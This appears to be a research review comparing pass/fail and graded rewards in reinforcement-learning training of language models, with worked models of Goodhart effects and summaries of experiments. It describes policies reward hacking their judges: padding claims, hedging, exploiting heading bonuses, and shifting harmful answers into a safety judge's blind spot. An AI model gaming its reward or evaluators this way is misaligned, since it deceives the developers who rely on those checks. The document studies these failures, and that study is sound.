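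Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. The policies stayed closer to the starting model than models fine-tuned on worked examples, and kept more of their earlier abilities. On a small task where many answers were equally correct, the researchers also calculated the perfect solution closest to the starting model and trained a network on it directly. That network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that reinforcement learning had moved further than it needed to.

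Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They assume that each output has its own adjustable parameter. The ratio between the probabilities of outputs $i$ and $j$ then changes according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the advantage of output $i$. Two passing outputs have the same advantage, so the more common one pulls ahead.

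Suppose that two answers pass, with starting probabilities of 6% and 3%, and that all failing answers are grouped as one. Under the equation, the ratio between the passing answers starts at 2 to 1 and grows to about 4 to 1 when the pass rate reaches 50%, 9 to 1 at 90% and 28 to 1 at 99%. A KL-penalized optimum would have kept it at 2 to 1. If the more common answer is a false positive, it ends up with nearly all the probability, even though the judge gives both answers the same reward. Sinha and colleagues observed this kind of collapse in a grid task with four equally rewarded regions, where the policy trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one.

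This effect favors whatever was common at the start, which isn't necessarily what is most biased. In the bell-curve example, the most common kind of passing output has a quality and a bias of about 1 each, below the average of 1.32. The larger danger is a habit that works on thousands of prompts at once, like the stock openers described earlier, because it can spread much faster than thousands of separate improvements in quality. The ideal policy's proportions then no longer apply.

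A weak penalty may not help much. With β = 0.001, which Chen, Li and Zou describe as typical, the penalty for the limiting policy in the bell-curve example is only 0.0025. A policy that adds 10 points of bias and no quality also passes almost every time. Its KL divergence is 50 nats, so its penalty is 0.05, a twentieth of the reward for one pass. The penalty still favors the less biased policy, but if the more biased one is easier to reach, the difference may be too small to matter. Mroueh cites an experiment in which a policy hacked a rule-based pass/fail reward when the penalty was low.

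### What if a rare output has a very large bias?

Bell curves make extreme values very rare, so a high score usually combines some quality with some bias. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains why. Fewer than 1% of values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it, so one component is very unlikely to supply that last standard deviation alone, and a high total most likely comes from a mixture. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

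With a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are less rare, and a slightly larger value is almost as likely as a large one. A very high total then usually comes almost entirely from one component. If that component is the bias, selecting for high scores improves quality very little.

Their analysis applies closely to a pass/fail reward, because they model optimization as keeping only outputs whose score is above a threshold. That is the limiting policy under a KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two results for this model when quality and bias are independent:

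- If the bias is heavy-tailed and the quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, mean quality among passing outputs returns to the starting policy's mean as the cutoff rises.
- If the bias has a light enough tail, such as a bell curve, and quality has no upper limit, mean quality grows without limit as the cutoff rises.

A simple example shows how the first result comes about. Let quality follow a standard bell curve as before, but let the bias be zero except for one output in a thousand, which contains a trick worth 10 points. With a cutoff of 2, only 4% of passing outputs contain the trick, and mean quality is 2.27. With a cutoff of 4, honest outputs that pass are so rare that 97% of passes contain the trick, and mean quality is 0.13. Had the bias followed a bell curve, the mean quality at that cutoff would have been 2.21. (A bias with a maximum of 10 isn't heavy-tailed in the strict sense,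 so in this example a cutoff far above 10 would eventually select for quality again.)

The first outcome is called catastrophic because selection achieves nothing. One reader objected that ending up where you started is hardly a catastrophe. A follow-up post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, shows that selection can't lower average quality if quality and bias are independent. For any fixed amount of bias, requiring a high total means requiring a high enough quality, which can only raise the average.

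Heavy tails also give the clearest argument for a cutoff. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the raw score is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy, and their quality need not improve. Suppose one output in a million has a score of 1,000. A policy that gives it 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only about 0.08 nats, yet its average score is 10 points higher. With a pass/fail reward, the same change raises the average reward by at most 0.01. A bounded reward prevents this kind of failure, as Kwa and colleagues note, but it doesn't prevent the other kind, in which outputs pass mainly because of bias.

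They also looked for heavy tails in two real reward models. They used one of the models to score 16,000 texts from a Llama model and found roughly a bell curve. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the best ones were so improbable that using them would have added far more KL divergence than the small gain justified. These results are mildly reassuring about those two models, but they are weaker evidence about a language model judge that accepts a stock phrase, since random samples may never contain the phrase and the search didn't cover every sequence.

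### What if quality and bias are not independent?

The encouraging result for light tails assumes independence, and Thomas and Kwa acknowledge that real judges violate this assumption. One commenter on their post argued that a judge can be accurate on ordinary outputs and fail completely on unusual ones, such as a manipulative research proposal, and that such failures don't resemble random error. Replying to another reader, one of the post's authors agreed that independence is a strong assumption but expected similar results to hold when it is substantially relaxed.

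Kwa and colleagues show how fragile the result is with an example in which quality follows a standard bell curve. For outputs within one standard deviation of average quality, the judge's bias follows a bell curve with a variance of 4, and for all other outputs it is zero. The bias averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail, so this judge looks better than one whose bias follows that bell curve for every output. But as the cutoff rises, mean quality among passing outputs falls back to zero, because only mediocre outputs can reach a very high score through a lucky error.

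Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which low-quality outputs tend to have the largest bias and the bias is heavy-tailed. As the cutoff rises, mean quality falls to the lowest possible value, so selection leaves the policy worse than it started. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, yet in earlier experiments, policies trained on reward models eventually got worse. They suspect that a similar dependence between quality and bias explains this.

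## What happens when the same judge is used with and without a cutoff?

Studies that trained policies on both pass/fail and graded rewards had mixed results. Adding a cutoff led a policy to exploit a safety judge more. In fact-checking, a pass/fail reward did less damage to a policy's general usefulness than a graded one. In programming, the two kinds of reward worked about equally well. The fact-checking comparison also changed how the judge checked an answer, so the cutoff alone may not explain that result.

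### A safety judge with a cutoff at 0.5

The cleanest comparison is in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), where Lee, Moon and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct not to help with harmful requests. Their judge, a commercial model called Jev, returns the probability *p* that an answer is harmful. In the graded runs, an answer to a harmful request received a reward of 1 − *p*. In the pass/fail runs, it received 1 if *p* was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Everything else stayed the same, including a separate graded penalty for refusing harmless requests. They ran each version twice, for 300 GRPO steps per run, with a weak KL penalty.

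The researchers looked for confident misses, which are harmful answers that Jev rates as less than 7% likely to be harmful. On human-labelled answers, Jev had 30 confident misses among 267 harmful answers and no confident false alarms. During training, the researchers used a second model, Qwen3Guard, to classify which answers were harmful, and its classifications never affected the reward.

If confident misses become significantly more common as a share of all answers to harmful requests, Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy is moving harm into the judge's blind spot. The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299:

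| Run | Harmful answers | Confident misses among harmful answers | Confident misses among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded, first run | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Graded, second run | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Pass/fail, first run | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Pass/fail, second run | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

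Both pass/fail runs met the criterion. Confident misses became rarer in all 11 runs that used Jev's graded score, significantly so in seven. Some of those runs used a second policy (Qwen2.5-7B), different training settings, or an extra reward for helpfulness.

The middle column rose under both rewards, so the remaining harm became more concentrated in the blind spot. The bigger difference was in harmful answers that Jev did not confidently pass, which fell by 72% and 78% in the two graded runs but by only 14% and about 50% in the pass/fail runs. One likely reason is that a harmful answer with *p* = 0.4 earned the full reward with the cutoff and only 0.6 without it. A stricter cutoff would fail that answer, but even a cutoff at 0.07 would pass every confident miss.

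### Why did the graded score work better for safety?

Jev's score contains some useful information even for its confident misses. In the labelled data, nearly half of its confident verdicts were at least 99% confident, but only about 5 of the 30 confident misses were. A confident miss therefore tends to get a slightly worse score than a harmless answer.

GRPO can turn that slight difference into a strong signal. Suppose a group of eight answers has seven refusals with *p* = 0.01 and one harmful answer with *p* = 0.06. With the cutoff, all eight get a reward of 1, so the policy learns nothing from the group. With the graded reward, the refusals get 0.99 and the harmful answer gets 0.94. Dividing by the group's small standard deviation gives the harmful answer an advantage of −2.47, the same as it would get as the only fail in a pass/fail group.

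The runs fit this explanation. With the cutoff, all eight rewards were equal in 92% of the groups for harmful requests, compared with 70% to 75% with the graded score. Lee and colleagues also point out that in the groups with a signal, the standard deviation of the rewards was about 0.41 with the cutoff and 0.06 without it. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels most of that difference, so the groups without a signal probably matter more.

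The same sensitivity to small score differences could make a graded reward worse with another judge. If seven answers scored 7.0 and one scored 7.1 because of its headings, the answer with headings would get an advantage of +2.47. The graded score helped here because its small differences carried information about harm.

### How strong is the evidence from the safety judge?

By the count of a second reference model, gpt-oss-120b, confident misses also rose in both pass/fail runs, from 1.42% to 1.98% of answers in one and from 1.49% to 2.16% in the other. However, the reference models probably label too many answers harmful. Two people checked 200 answers from two of the graded runs. Of the 60 that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, only 13.3% received a final human label of "harmful". Nobody checked the pass/fail runs this way, so it is uncertain how much of their rise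 reflects answers that are actually harmful.

The rise may also depend on the subject of the request. On medical and mental-health requests, confident misses rose by 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points in the two pass/fail runs. On all other requests they rose by about one point, which was not significant. Lee and colleagues made this split after seeing the results. Also, gpt-oss-120b's judgments showed no significant change on the health requests.

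A developer who relied on a standard benchmark might have missed the problem. On HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, the original policy complied 28.7% of the time. The pass/fail policies complied 16.3% and 16.7% of the time, and the graded policies 4.0% and 15.3%. Both rewards appeared to make the policy safer, and in the second pair of runs their compliance rates differed by only 1.4 percentage points.

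A graded score isn't always safe either. When the researchers replaced Jev with an open model called WildGuard and kept the graded reward, the rate of confident misses, as judged by gpt-oss-120b, rose in both runs. The rise was significant in one, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the answers responsible for that rise began with a refusal and then gave the harmful content. Qwen3Guard's ratings showed almost no change in these runs because it did not count most such answers as unsafe.

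Not every pass/fail reward increased the number of confident misses. Lee and colleagues also trained policies on yes/no verdicts from GPT-4o mini. Confident misses rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, but none of these changes was significant. Lee and colleagues did not try Jev with a cutoff on Qwen.

### Did a cutoff protect the fact-checking reward?

Chen and colleagues' results look much better for pass/fail rewards. Their reward is a yes/no check of a whole answer against retrieved documents. They compared it with VeriScore, a graded reward that splits an answer into separate claims and scores it by the share that the documents support.

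They measured hallucination as the share of incorrect claims in long answers, such as biographies. To see whether the policy remained useful, they ran ten other tests, including AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to general requests. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Reward used in training | Hallucination | AlpacaEval | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 61.9% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
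| Quality rating from 0 to 10 | 65.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore, graded | 40.6% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Whole answer, pass/fail | 37.5% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The pass/fail reward reduced hallucination slightly more than VeriScore did and avoided nearly all of the loss on AlpacaEval. The smaller Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern. With the pass/fail reward, its hallucination rate fell from 66.2% to 37.7% and its AlpacaEval score was 43.0. With VeriScore, the rate fell to 46.9% and the score was 38.4.

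But the two rewards differ in more than the cutoff. VeriScore checks claims one by one and requires evidence for each, while the pass/fail reward checks the answer as a whole and accepts claims that the documents don't mention. They also retrieve different amounts of text. The VeriScore run stopped after 1,000 steps because the policy's other abilities were getting worse, while the other runs typically lasted 2,000. More training might have reduced hallucination further, but it would probably have reduced usefulness further too.

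Two further experiments help separate these explanations. In one, Chen and colleagues cut VeriScore at 0.5, so an answer passed if the documents supported at least half of its claims. The reward remained sensitive to style, and the policy still became less useful. In the other, they kept the whole-answer checker but had it rate answers from 0 to 10. The policy learned to write in styles that the checker overrated.

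| | Graded reward | Pass/fail reward |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked one by one | Policy became less useful | Policy became less useful |
| Whole answer checked | Policy exploited a bias towards certain styles | Policy stayed useful |

Neither a cutoff nor a whole-answer check was enough alone. Only the top row compares the same judge with and without a cutoff. In the bottom row, the checker's task differed between the two versions. The rating measured the checker's confidence that the answer had no errors. Two accurate answers could get an 8 and a 10 because one was written more convincingly, whereas the yes/no version would give both a reward of 1.

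### Why did cutting VeriScore at 0.5 fail?

A simple calculation suggests why the two pass/fail rewards behaved so differently. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, and each has an independent 40% chance of being correct, close to the rate for Qwen3-8B before training. The policy could pad the answer with five obviously true claims, or it could shorten the answer to two of its original claims. If the checkers make no mistakes, the expected rewards are:

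| Answer | Share of correct claims | Pass if at least half are correct | Pass only if all are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.0001 |
| Ten claims plus five obvious ones | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.0001 |
| Two claims | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

Padding raises the graded reward, and it raises the reward with a cutoff at one half even more. It has no effect when every claim has to be correct, because extra true claims can't cancel out a false one. The effect on the graded reward matches what Chen and colleagues observed with the graded VeriScore, which led the policy to add irrelevant facts and replace details with trivially true general statements.

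The last column has its own weakness, since a policy can pass more often by saying less. Chen and colleagues saw this when training with a KL penalty of 0.001. The policy wrote very short, uninformative answers that contained few errors but did worse on AlpacaEval. A penalty of 0.003 prevented this. Their main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 without this problem, so the failure presumably occurred in the smaller model, for which they chose 0.003.

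Even the successful run moved some way in this direction. On biographies this was an improvement, because the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. The policy also learned to answer "I don't know" to 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, because an answer that makes no claim can't contradict anything. When the researchers told it to guess, it was about as accurate as before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

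### Partial credit for computer programs

In programming, a natural graded reward is the share of tests a program passes, and the natural cutoff is 100%. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the graded reward with the pass/fail reward using the same tests, with 768 training steps and no KL penalty. They evaluated the policies on new problems by the chance that a single program passes every test (pass@1) and the chance that at least one of 16 does (pass@16). RLOO is a method similar to GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

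| Starting model and method | Pass@1, graded | Pass@1, pass/fail | Pass@16, graded | Pass@16, pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.9% | 40.6% | 55.6% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 40.8% | 41.0% | 57.1% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 44.2% | 46.4% | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.8% | 22.9% | 28.8% | 30.5% |

The two rewards gave almost the same pass@1 in three of the four comparisons, and the pass/fail reward was 2.2 points better in the other. It was also consistently about two points better in pass@16. In the first comparison, the graded reward led early in training, but its lead disappeared.

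This is surprising because the graded reward provides a signal even when no program in a group passes every test. To test this signal, the researchers took 392 such groups from early in training and made one small update from each. On average, the update had almost no effect on the probability of a known correct program.

Part of the problem is that a program that passes a larger share of tests isn't always closer to being correct. In one example, a program with an unsuitable method passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, while a program with nearly the right method scored lower because of a small mistake. A language model sorted the failed programs into those that needed only a small fix and those with the wrong approach. In 116 of the 318 groups that contained both kinds, a program with the wrong approach had the highest score. In 57.4% of all 392 groups, training would have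 reinforced at least one program with the wrong approach and discouraged at least one that was nearly correct.

Li and colleagues tried two ways to improve the graded reward. Giving harder tests more weight produced a pass@1 of 40.4%. Starting with partial credit and switching to pass/fail after 256 steps produced 40.6%, the same as using pass/fail throughout.

The pass/fail reward had an advantage in this comparison because the final evaluation also required a program to pass every test. A developer who cared about partly working programs might prefer the policy trained with partial credit. The study also didn't include a biased judge like the one in the vaccine example, so it is better evidence that partial credit can push a policy in the wrong direction than that a cutoff protects against bias.

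### Grouping scores instead of cutting them once

Viswanathan and colleagues tested a method that lies between a raw score and a cutoff. It scores each answer four times, randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's units each time, and uses the variation to estimate how uncertain the score is. It then groups answers whose scores are probably close together and gives every answer in a group the same whole-number reward. For example, scores of 9.1, 8.9, 7.0, 6.8 and 3.0 might become 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The number of levels depends on the answers, and there is no fixed pass mark.

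In their first experiment, they deliberately biased reward models towards hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". In most of the training examples, the preferred answer followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the remaining 10% or 20%, the preferred answer was hedged and the other was equally good but confident. They then trained policies on each reward model, with three runs per setting.

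With the raw score, the policies first got better at following instructions and then got worse. When 20% of the examples favored hedging, the policies hedged heavily. One answered a riddle with "I am a casino possibly a nightclub but likely a casino." Grouping the scores reduced the hedging but didn't eliminate it, and preserved the policy's ability to follow instructions. A simpler method, which limited the most extreme 20% of scores, worked well when 10% of the examples favored hedging but failed badly when 20% did.

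Their second experiment used four existing reward models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each, using raw or grouped scores and a weaker or stronger KL penalty, and tested the policies on instruction-following and two sets of math problems. In 10 of the 24 comparisons between grouped and raw scores, grouping was better by more than one standard deviation, and the researchers report no significant losses in the other 14.

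That result is weaker than it sounds because each setting had only three runs. With the Skywork V2 reward model, accuracy on the harder mathematics problems fell from 51.6% with raw scores to 33.4% with grouped ones. This drop doesn't count as a loss because the grouped runs varied so much, with a standard deviation of 28.3 points. Those figures fit two runs near 50% and one near zero, and the paper confirms that one run failed by answering the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question. A rise from 51.9% to 52.6% with another reward model, however, counts as a significant gain.

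Some policies trained on raw scores failed in the same way, and grouping helped most where raw scores had produced very poor or erratic results. With the ArmoRM reward model and the stronger KL penalty, average accuracy on the same problems was 20.8% with raw scores and 45.1% with grouping. The untrained policy scored 47.2%, so grouping prevented most of the damage from training but didn't improve the policy.

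None of these training runs used a single cutoff. Viswanathan and colleagues tested one only on a fixed set of answers, placing it at the median score. For one reward model, this cutoff reduced the chance of ranking a good answer above a bad one from 99.2% to 67.6%, but raised the chance of treating two equally good or bad answers as equal from 42.4% to 60.4%. With grouping, the two figures were 97.4% and 52.5%. For all four reward models, the average of the two measures was lower with the median cutoff than with the raw score. The median is a poor cutoff because it passes about half the answers however many are good.

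### Why do the results disagree?

A plausible explanation is that a cutoff helps when the differences it erases are mostly bias and hurts when they are mostly quality. This is an inference from the experiments, and no study has tested it directly. Jev's cutoff erased useful information by treating an answer with a 6% chance of being harmful the same as one with a 1% chance. The yes/no fact-checker ignored how convincing an accurate answer seemed, which wasn't useful information. In programming, partial credit was informative on some problems and misleading on others, and the choice of reward made little difference.

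*Crossing the Reward Bridge* also compares a pass/fail rule with a graded one, using mathematics questions. The pass/fail rule gave a reward of 1 if an answer contained the reference answer, and the graded rule rewarded word overlap with the reference answer. Training with the pass/fail rule raised accuracy from 43.4% to 57.2%, while training with the graded rule lowered it to 41.7%. The paper also reports better results from a language model's graded scores than from pass/fail rules, but that comparison changes the grader as well as the form of the reward.

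Where the cutoff is set also matters, but a stricter cutoff is not always enough. Requiring every claim to be correct stopped the padding that a cutoff at one half would reward. Requiring Jev to give at least a 93% probability that an answer is harmless would still pass every harmful answer that Jev confidently rates as harmless. A strict cutoff therefore works best when the judge rarely makes confident mistakes and a superficial feature can't make up for a real fault. The vaccine judge fails the second condition because it adds a point for headings to the same total that measures quality.

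The number of levels may explain why grouping did better than Jev's cutoff. With three or more levels, the answers in a group are less likely to all get the same reward, so the policy can keep learning from differences that a single cutoff would erase. Each extra boundary also adds a point where a biased feature can change the reward. Lee and colleagues did not try three or five levels, and the other training comparisons don't isolate the effect of adding a level.

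Cole recommends at least three grades for a different reason, to help developers notice when scores change. Using a judge with seven criteria, Cole moved the scores for one criterion at a time to 1.5 times their original distance from the cutoff, which changes no pass/fail verdict. With a third grade, a statistical test on 1,024 outputs detected the change at least 96.5% of the time, given the full score distributions before and after.

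But more grades don't reveal every kind of bias. If a writing style raises the score on every criterion in the same proportions as a real improvement would, the grades look the same either way. Cole constructed two policies with identical grade distributions but estimated accuracies 18 points apart. Four searches through outputs from ordinary training found no exact example, so this may be rare in practice.

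## Do outputs pile up just over the cutoff?

With a cutoff of 7, a score of 7.1 earns as much as a score of 9.1, so it might seem natural for a trained policy's scores to gather just above 7. In the bell-curve model they usually don't. A policy whose scores vary needs a high average to keep its weaker outputs above the cutoff. With a spread of 1, a pass rate of 99% requires a mean score of 9.33. (A real scale that ends at 10 would squash the top of that curve.)

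During training, many outputs do land just over the cutoff. The share scoring between 7 and 7.5 rises from 9% when the mean score is 6 to a peak of 20% when the mean is 7.25, then falls to 2% by the time the pass rate reaches 99%. A developer who looked halfway through training could easily mistake this temporary increase for a pile-up.

A more consistent policy can stay much closer to the cutoff:

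| Spread of scores | Mean needed for a 99% pass rate | Share scoring 7 to 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.33 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 8.16 | 8% |
| 0.25 | 7.58 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 7.23 | 99% |

So the answer depends on whether training raises the scores or narrows their spread.

### Raising the mean and narrowing the spread

Suppose training adjusts the mean *m* and the spread *s* by plain gradient ascent on the pass rate *p*. With a cutoff at *t* and $z = (m-t)/s$, the slopes are

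$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial m} = \frac{\varphi(z)}{s}, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial s} = -\frac{z\,\varphi(z)}{s}$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. As before, a wider spread helps below the cutoff and a narrower one helps above it. Once *z* is greater than 1, narrowing the spread by a tenth of a point gains more than raising the mean by a tenth.

If *m* and *s* move in proportion to these slopes, $(m-t)^2 + s^2$ stays constant because the changes in its two terms cancel. A policy that starts with a mean of 6 and a spread of 1 therefore moves along a circle of radius 1.41 around the cutoff. Its spread grows to 1.41 as the mean reaches 7, then shrinks. At a pass rate of 99%, the mean is 8.30 and the spread is 0.56, and only 7% of outputs score between 7 and 7.5. With unlimited training, the mean would go from 1 below the cutoff to nearly 1.41 above it, approaching 8.41.

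The exact figures depend on how the parameters control the curve, and a language model has no single parameter that sets the spread of its scores. But optimizing the pass rate does not itself push the mean back down towards 7.

### What limits the overshoot?

A cost can pull it back. For instance, the developer might subtract a little reward for each extra word, and higher-scoring answers might be longer. If each point of mean score costs *c*, the policy does best by maximizing the pass rate minus the cost of its margin:

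$$\Phi(z) - c\,s\,z$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\varphi(z) = c\,s$$

The policy stops where one more step up would gain as much in pass rate as it costs. (The equation also has a negative solution, which is a minimum.) For a cutoff of 7:

| Spread | Cost per point | Best *z* | Best mean | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.04 | 9.04 | 97.9% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.18 | 8.18 | 88.0% |
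| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.35 | 8.18 | 99.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.66 | 7.83 | 95.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.45 | 7.24 | 99.3% |

At a spread of 1, raising the penalty per point from 0.05 to 0.2 lowers the mean by less than a point. Narrowing the spread to 0.1 then lowers it by almost another point. With a spread of 1 and a penalty of 0.4 or more per point, no increase in the mean raises the expected pass rate enough to offset the penalty, so optimization doesn't move the policy toward the cutoff.

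A typical KL penalty is far smaller than this. With a weight of 0.001 and a starting mean of 6, raising the mean by one point when it is near 10 adds about 0.004 to the penalty.

Judge noise also makes a pile-up less likely, because a margin above the cutoff raises the expected pass rate even when the policy's outputs don't vary in quality. If the noise is redrawn at each grading, an answer that deserves exactly 7 passes only half the time.

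A weakening training signal probably limits the overshoot in practice. At a mean of 9.33, raising every score by 0.1 adds only 0.24 percentage points to the pass rate, and in most groups of eight, all eight outputs get the same result. The mean would rise very slowly, and a run of ordinary length would end before it got much higher.

### Dropping failures without moving the passes

The bell-curve model assumes that the policy improves its answers in general. The ideal policy under a weak KL penalty instead drops the failing outputs and keeps the passing ones in their original proportions. If the starting mean is 6 and the spread is 1, 58% of the remaining outputs score between 7 and 7.5, and their average is 7.53. On a harder prompt with a starting mean of 4, that share is 83% and the average is 7.28.

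A histogram of these scores would show no outputs below 7 and most outputs just above it. Barely passing answers were already the most common kind of pass, and training has only removed the failures, without moving any answer towards the cutoff. A real policy learns habits that apply to many prompts, so training probably comes closer to shifting the whole curve, but it could both shift the curve and remove some failures.

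Other exploits are all-or-nothing. If a stock phrase lifts an answer from 3 to 9, the policy's outputs score 9, and they would also score 9 if the cutoff were 5 or 8. The heading bonus is different because it always adds one point. Any answer that passes only because of its headings would have scored between 6 and 7 without them, so it must now score between 7 and 8.

A pile-up is therefore most likely when the policy can control its score finely and each extra point has some drawback. A varied policy that can raise its score with little drawback should overshoot the cutoff. When the exploited feature is either present or absent, where scores land depends mostly on that feature, not the cutoff.

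### The same problem with paperclips

An older argument about advanced AI also predicts an overshoot. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a very capable AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. Even with this limited target, the AI might consume enormous resources, because it could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly and could always make success slightly more probable by checking again.

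*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) considers a satisficer, an agent that accepts a good-enough result. In Armstrong's version, a result is good enough once its expected value reaches a target. With a target of nine paperclips, the agent can stop when it is 90% sure it has made ten. Armstrong argues that this isn't safe either, because a satisficer that can rewrite itself may find that becoming a maximizer is the easiest way to reach the target.

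One reader of the post proposed a different formal version, in which the utility is 1 if the result exceeds the target and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximizes the average of this utility maximizes its probability of success, which is also what training with a pass/fail reward does.

Armstrong's satisficer applies the limit to the average, so a 90% chance of passing can be enough. A pass/fail reward applies the limit to each output, and training then maximizes the average, so 99% is better than 90%, and 99.9% is better still. A developer who preferred Armstrong's approach could stop training at a chosen pass rate. In the bell-curve model with a spread of 1, stopping at 90% would leave the mean at 8.28.

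The parallel is imperfect. Bostrom's AI makes plans and doubts its own memory, but a policy can overshoot without planning because training reinforces whatever passes more often. Bostrom's argument also depends on extra checking having almost no downside for the AI, which corresponds to *c* = 0 in the margin model. With any fixed *c* above zero, there is a definite point at which adding margin stops being worthwhile.

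### A checker that tolerated small errors

No published experiment seems to show directly how scores are distributed around the cutoff for a policy trained against a biased judge. The closest is probably a set of runs by Egashira and colleagues, who set their arithmetic checker to pass wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. An answer passed if its relative error, the size of the error divided by the size of the correct answer, was below a threshold of 0.1 or 1. With the 0.1 threshold, if the correct answer was 79.637, the checker passed anything between about 71.7 and 87.6.

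By about step 50, the checker was passing nearly every output, right or wrong. With so little signal left, accuracy stalled:

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B, exactly correct | OLMo3-7B, exactly correct |
|---|---|---|
| No tolerance | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Relative error below 0.1 | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Relative error below 1 | 66.9% | 50.8% |

These figures rule out a pile-up of the whole distribution at the edge of the tolerance, because at least half of each policy's answers had no error. The other answers might have been anywhere, since Egashira and colleagues do not report how large the errors were. Making the tolerance ten times wider lowered accuracy by only two to four points, so the extra room for error evidently didn't make the policies' arithmetic much less exact.

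Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range so that it lay entirely on one side of the correct answer. This checker passed strictly fewer wrong answers but led to lower accuracy, especially for OLMo. They suggest the one-sided range pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

The margin model gives a reason for this. If the checker accepts errors in both directions, the correct answer is in the middle of the accepted range, so aiming for it gives the largest margin. If the checker accepts only errors on the high side, the correct answer is at the edge, so a policy that sometimes misses its target passes more often by aiming a little too high. On this reading, the policy got worse because it moved away from the edge rather than piling up there. A histogram of the errors would show whether that happened.

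A stronger starting model fared worse with the tolerant checker. When Egashira and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, accuracy tended to fall during training at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.0001. They think this model could already get nearly correct answers, so rewarding those answers did little to encourage improvement. In another run, with a variant of GRPO, accuracy held steady until about step 200 and then slipped as the policy began to produce more near misses, a drift the reward does nothing to prevent once every output passes.

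They also tested whether a policy could aim for a range of lengths, using a checker that passed any output whose length fell within a set interval. In most runs, fewer than 30% of wrong answers passed, even late in training. Intervals were easier to exploit when they were wider or around 300, close to the policy's normal output length. A policy that can't reliably hit a range of lengths would have trouble keeping its scores a few tenths of a point above a judge's cutoff.

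### Cutoffs in other tasks

An image task offers the best evidence that outputs can stay in a band just above a cutoff. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to draw a box around an object in a photograph. The score was the area shared by the drawn box and the correct one, divided by the total area that the two boxes cover, so a perfect box scores 1. Some policies received the score itself as the reward, and others received a pass or fail with a cutoff at 0.5 or 0.75. On new images, the policies' most likely boxes did as follows:

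| Reward used in training | Score above 0.5 | Score above 0.75 | Score above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 78% | 63% | 39% |
| Pass above 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |
| Pass above 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |

With a cutoff of 0.5, 62% of the boxes that passed scored 0.75 or less. For policies trained on the score itself, only 19% of the boxes above 0.5 scored that low. Scores also clustered just above the cutoff when it was raised to 0.75, where 62% of the boxes that passed scored 0.9 or less, compared with 38% for policies trained on the score.

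So these policies did not exceed the cutoff by much, presumably because drawing more accurate boxes is hard to learn and brought no extra reward. But the bands are wide, so the boxes between 0.5 and 0.75 may have been spread evenly across that range or bunched at 0.51. The score also measured true quality, so there was no bias to exploit. The experiment therefore shows how much quality a policy can fail to learn under a cutoff, but not whether it would use a judge's bias to get just past one.

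In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained policies to bid in auctions against a rival that always bid 5. A losing bid earns nothing, and a winning bid earns the value of the item minus the bid. The best bid is therefore just above the cutoff of 5, and bidding any higher lowers the reward.

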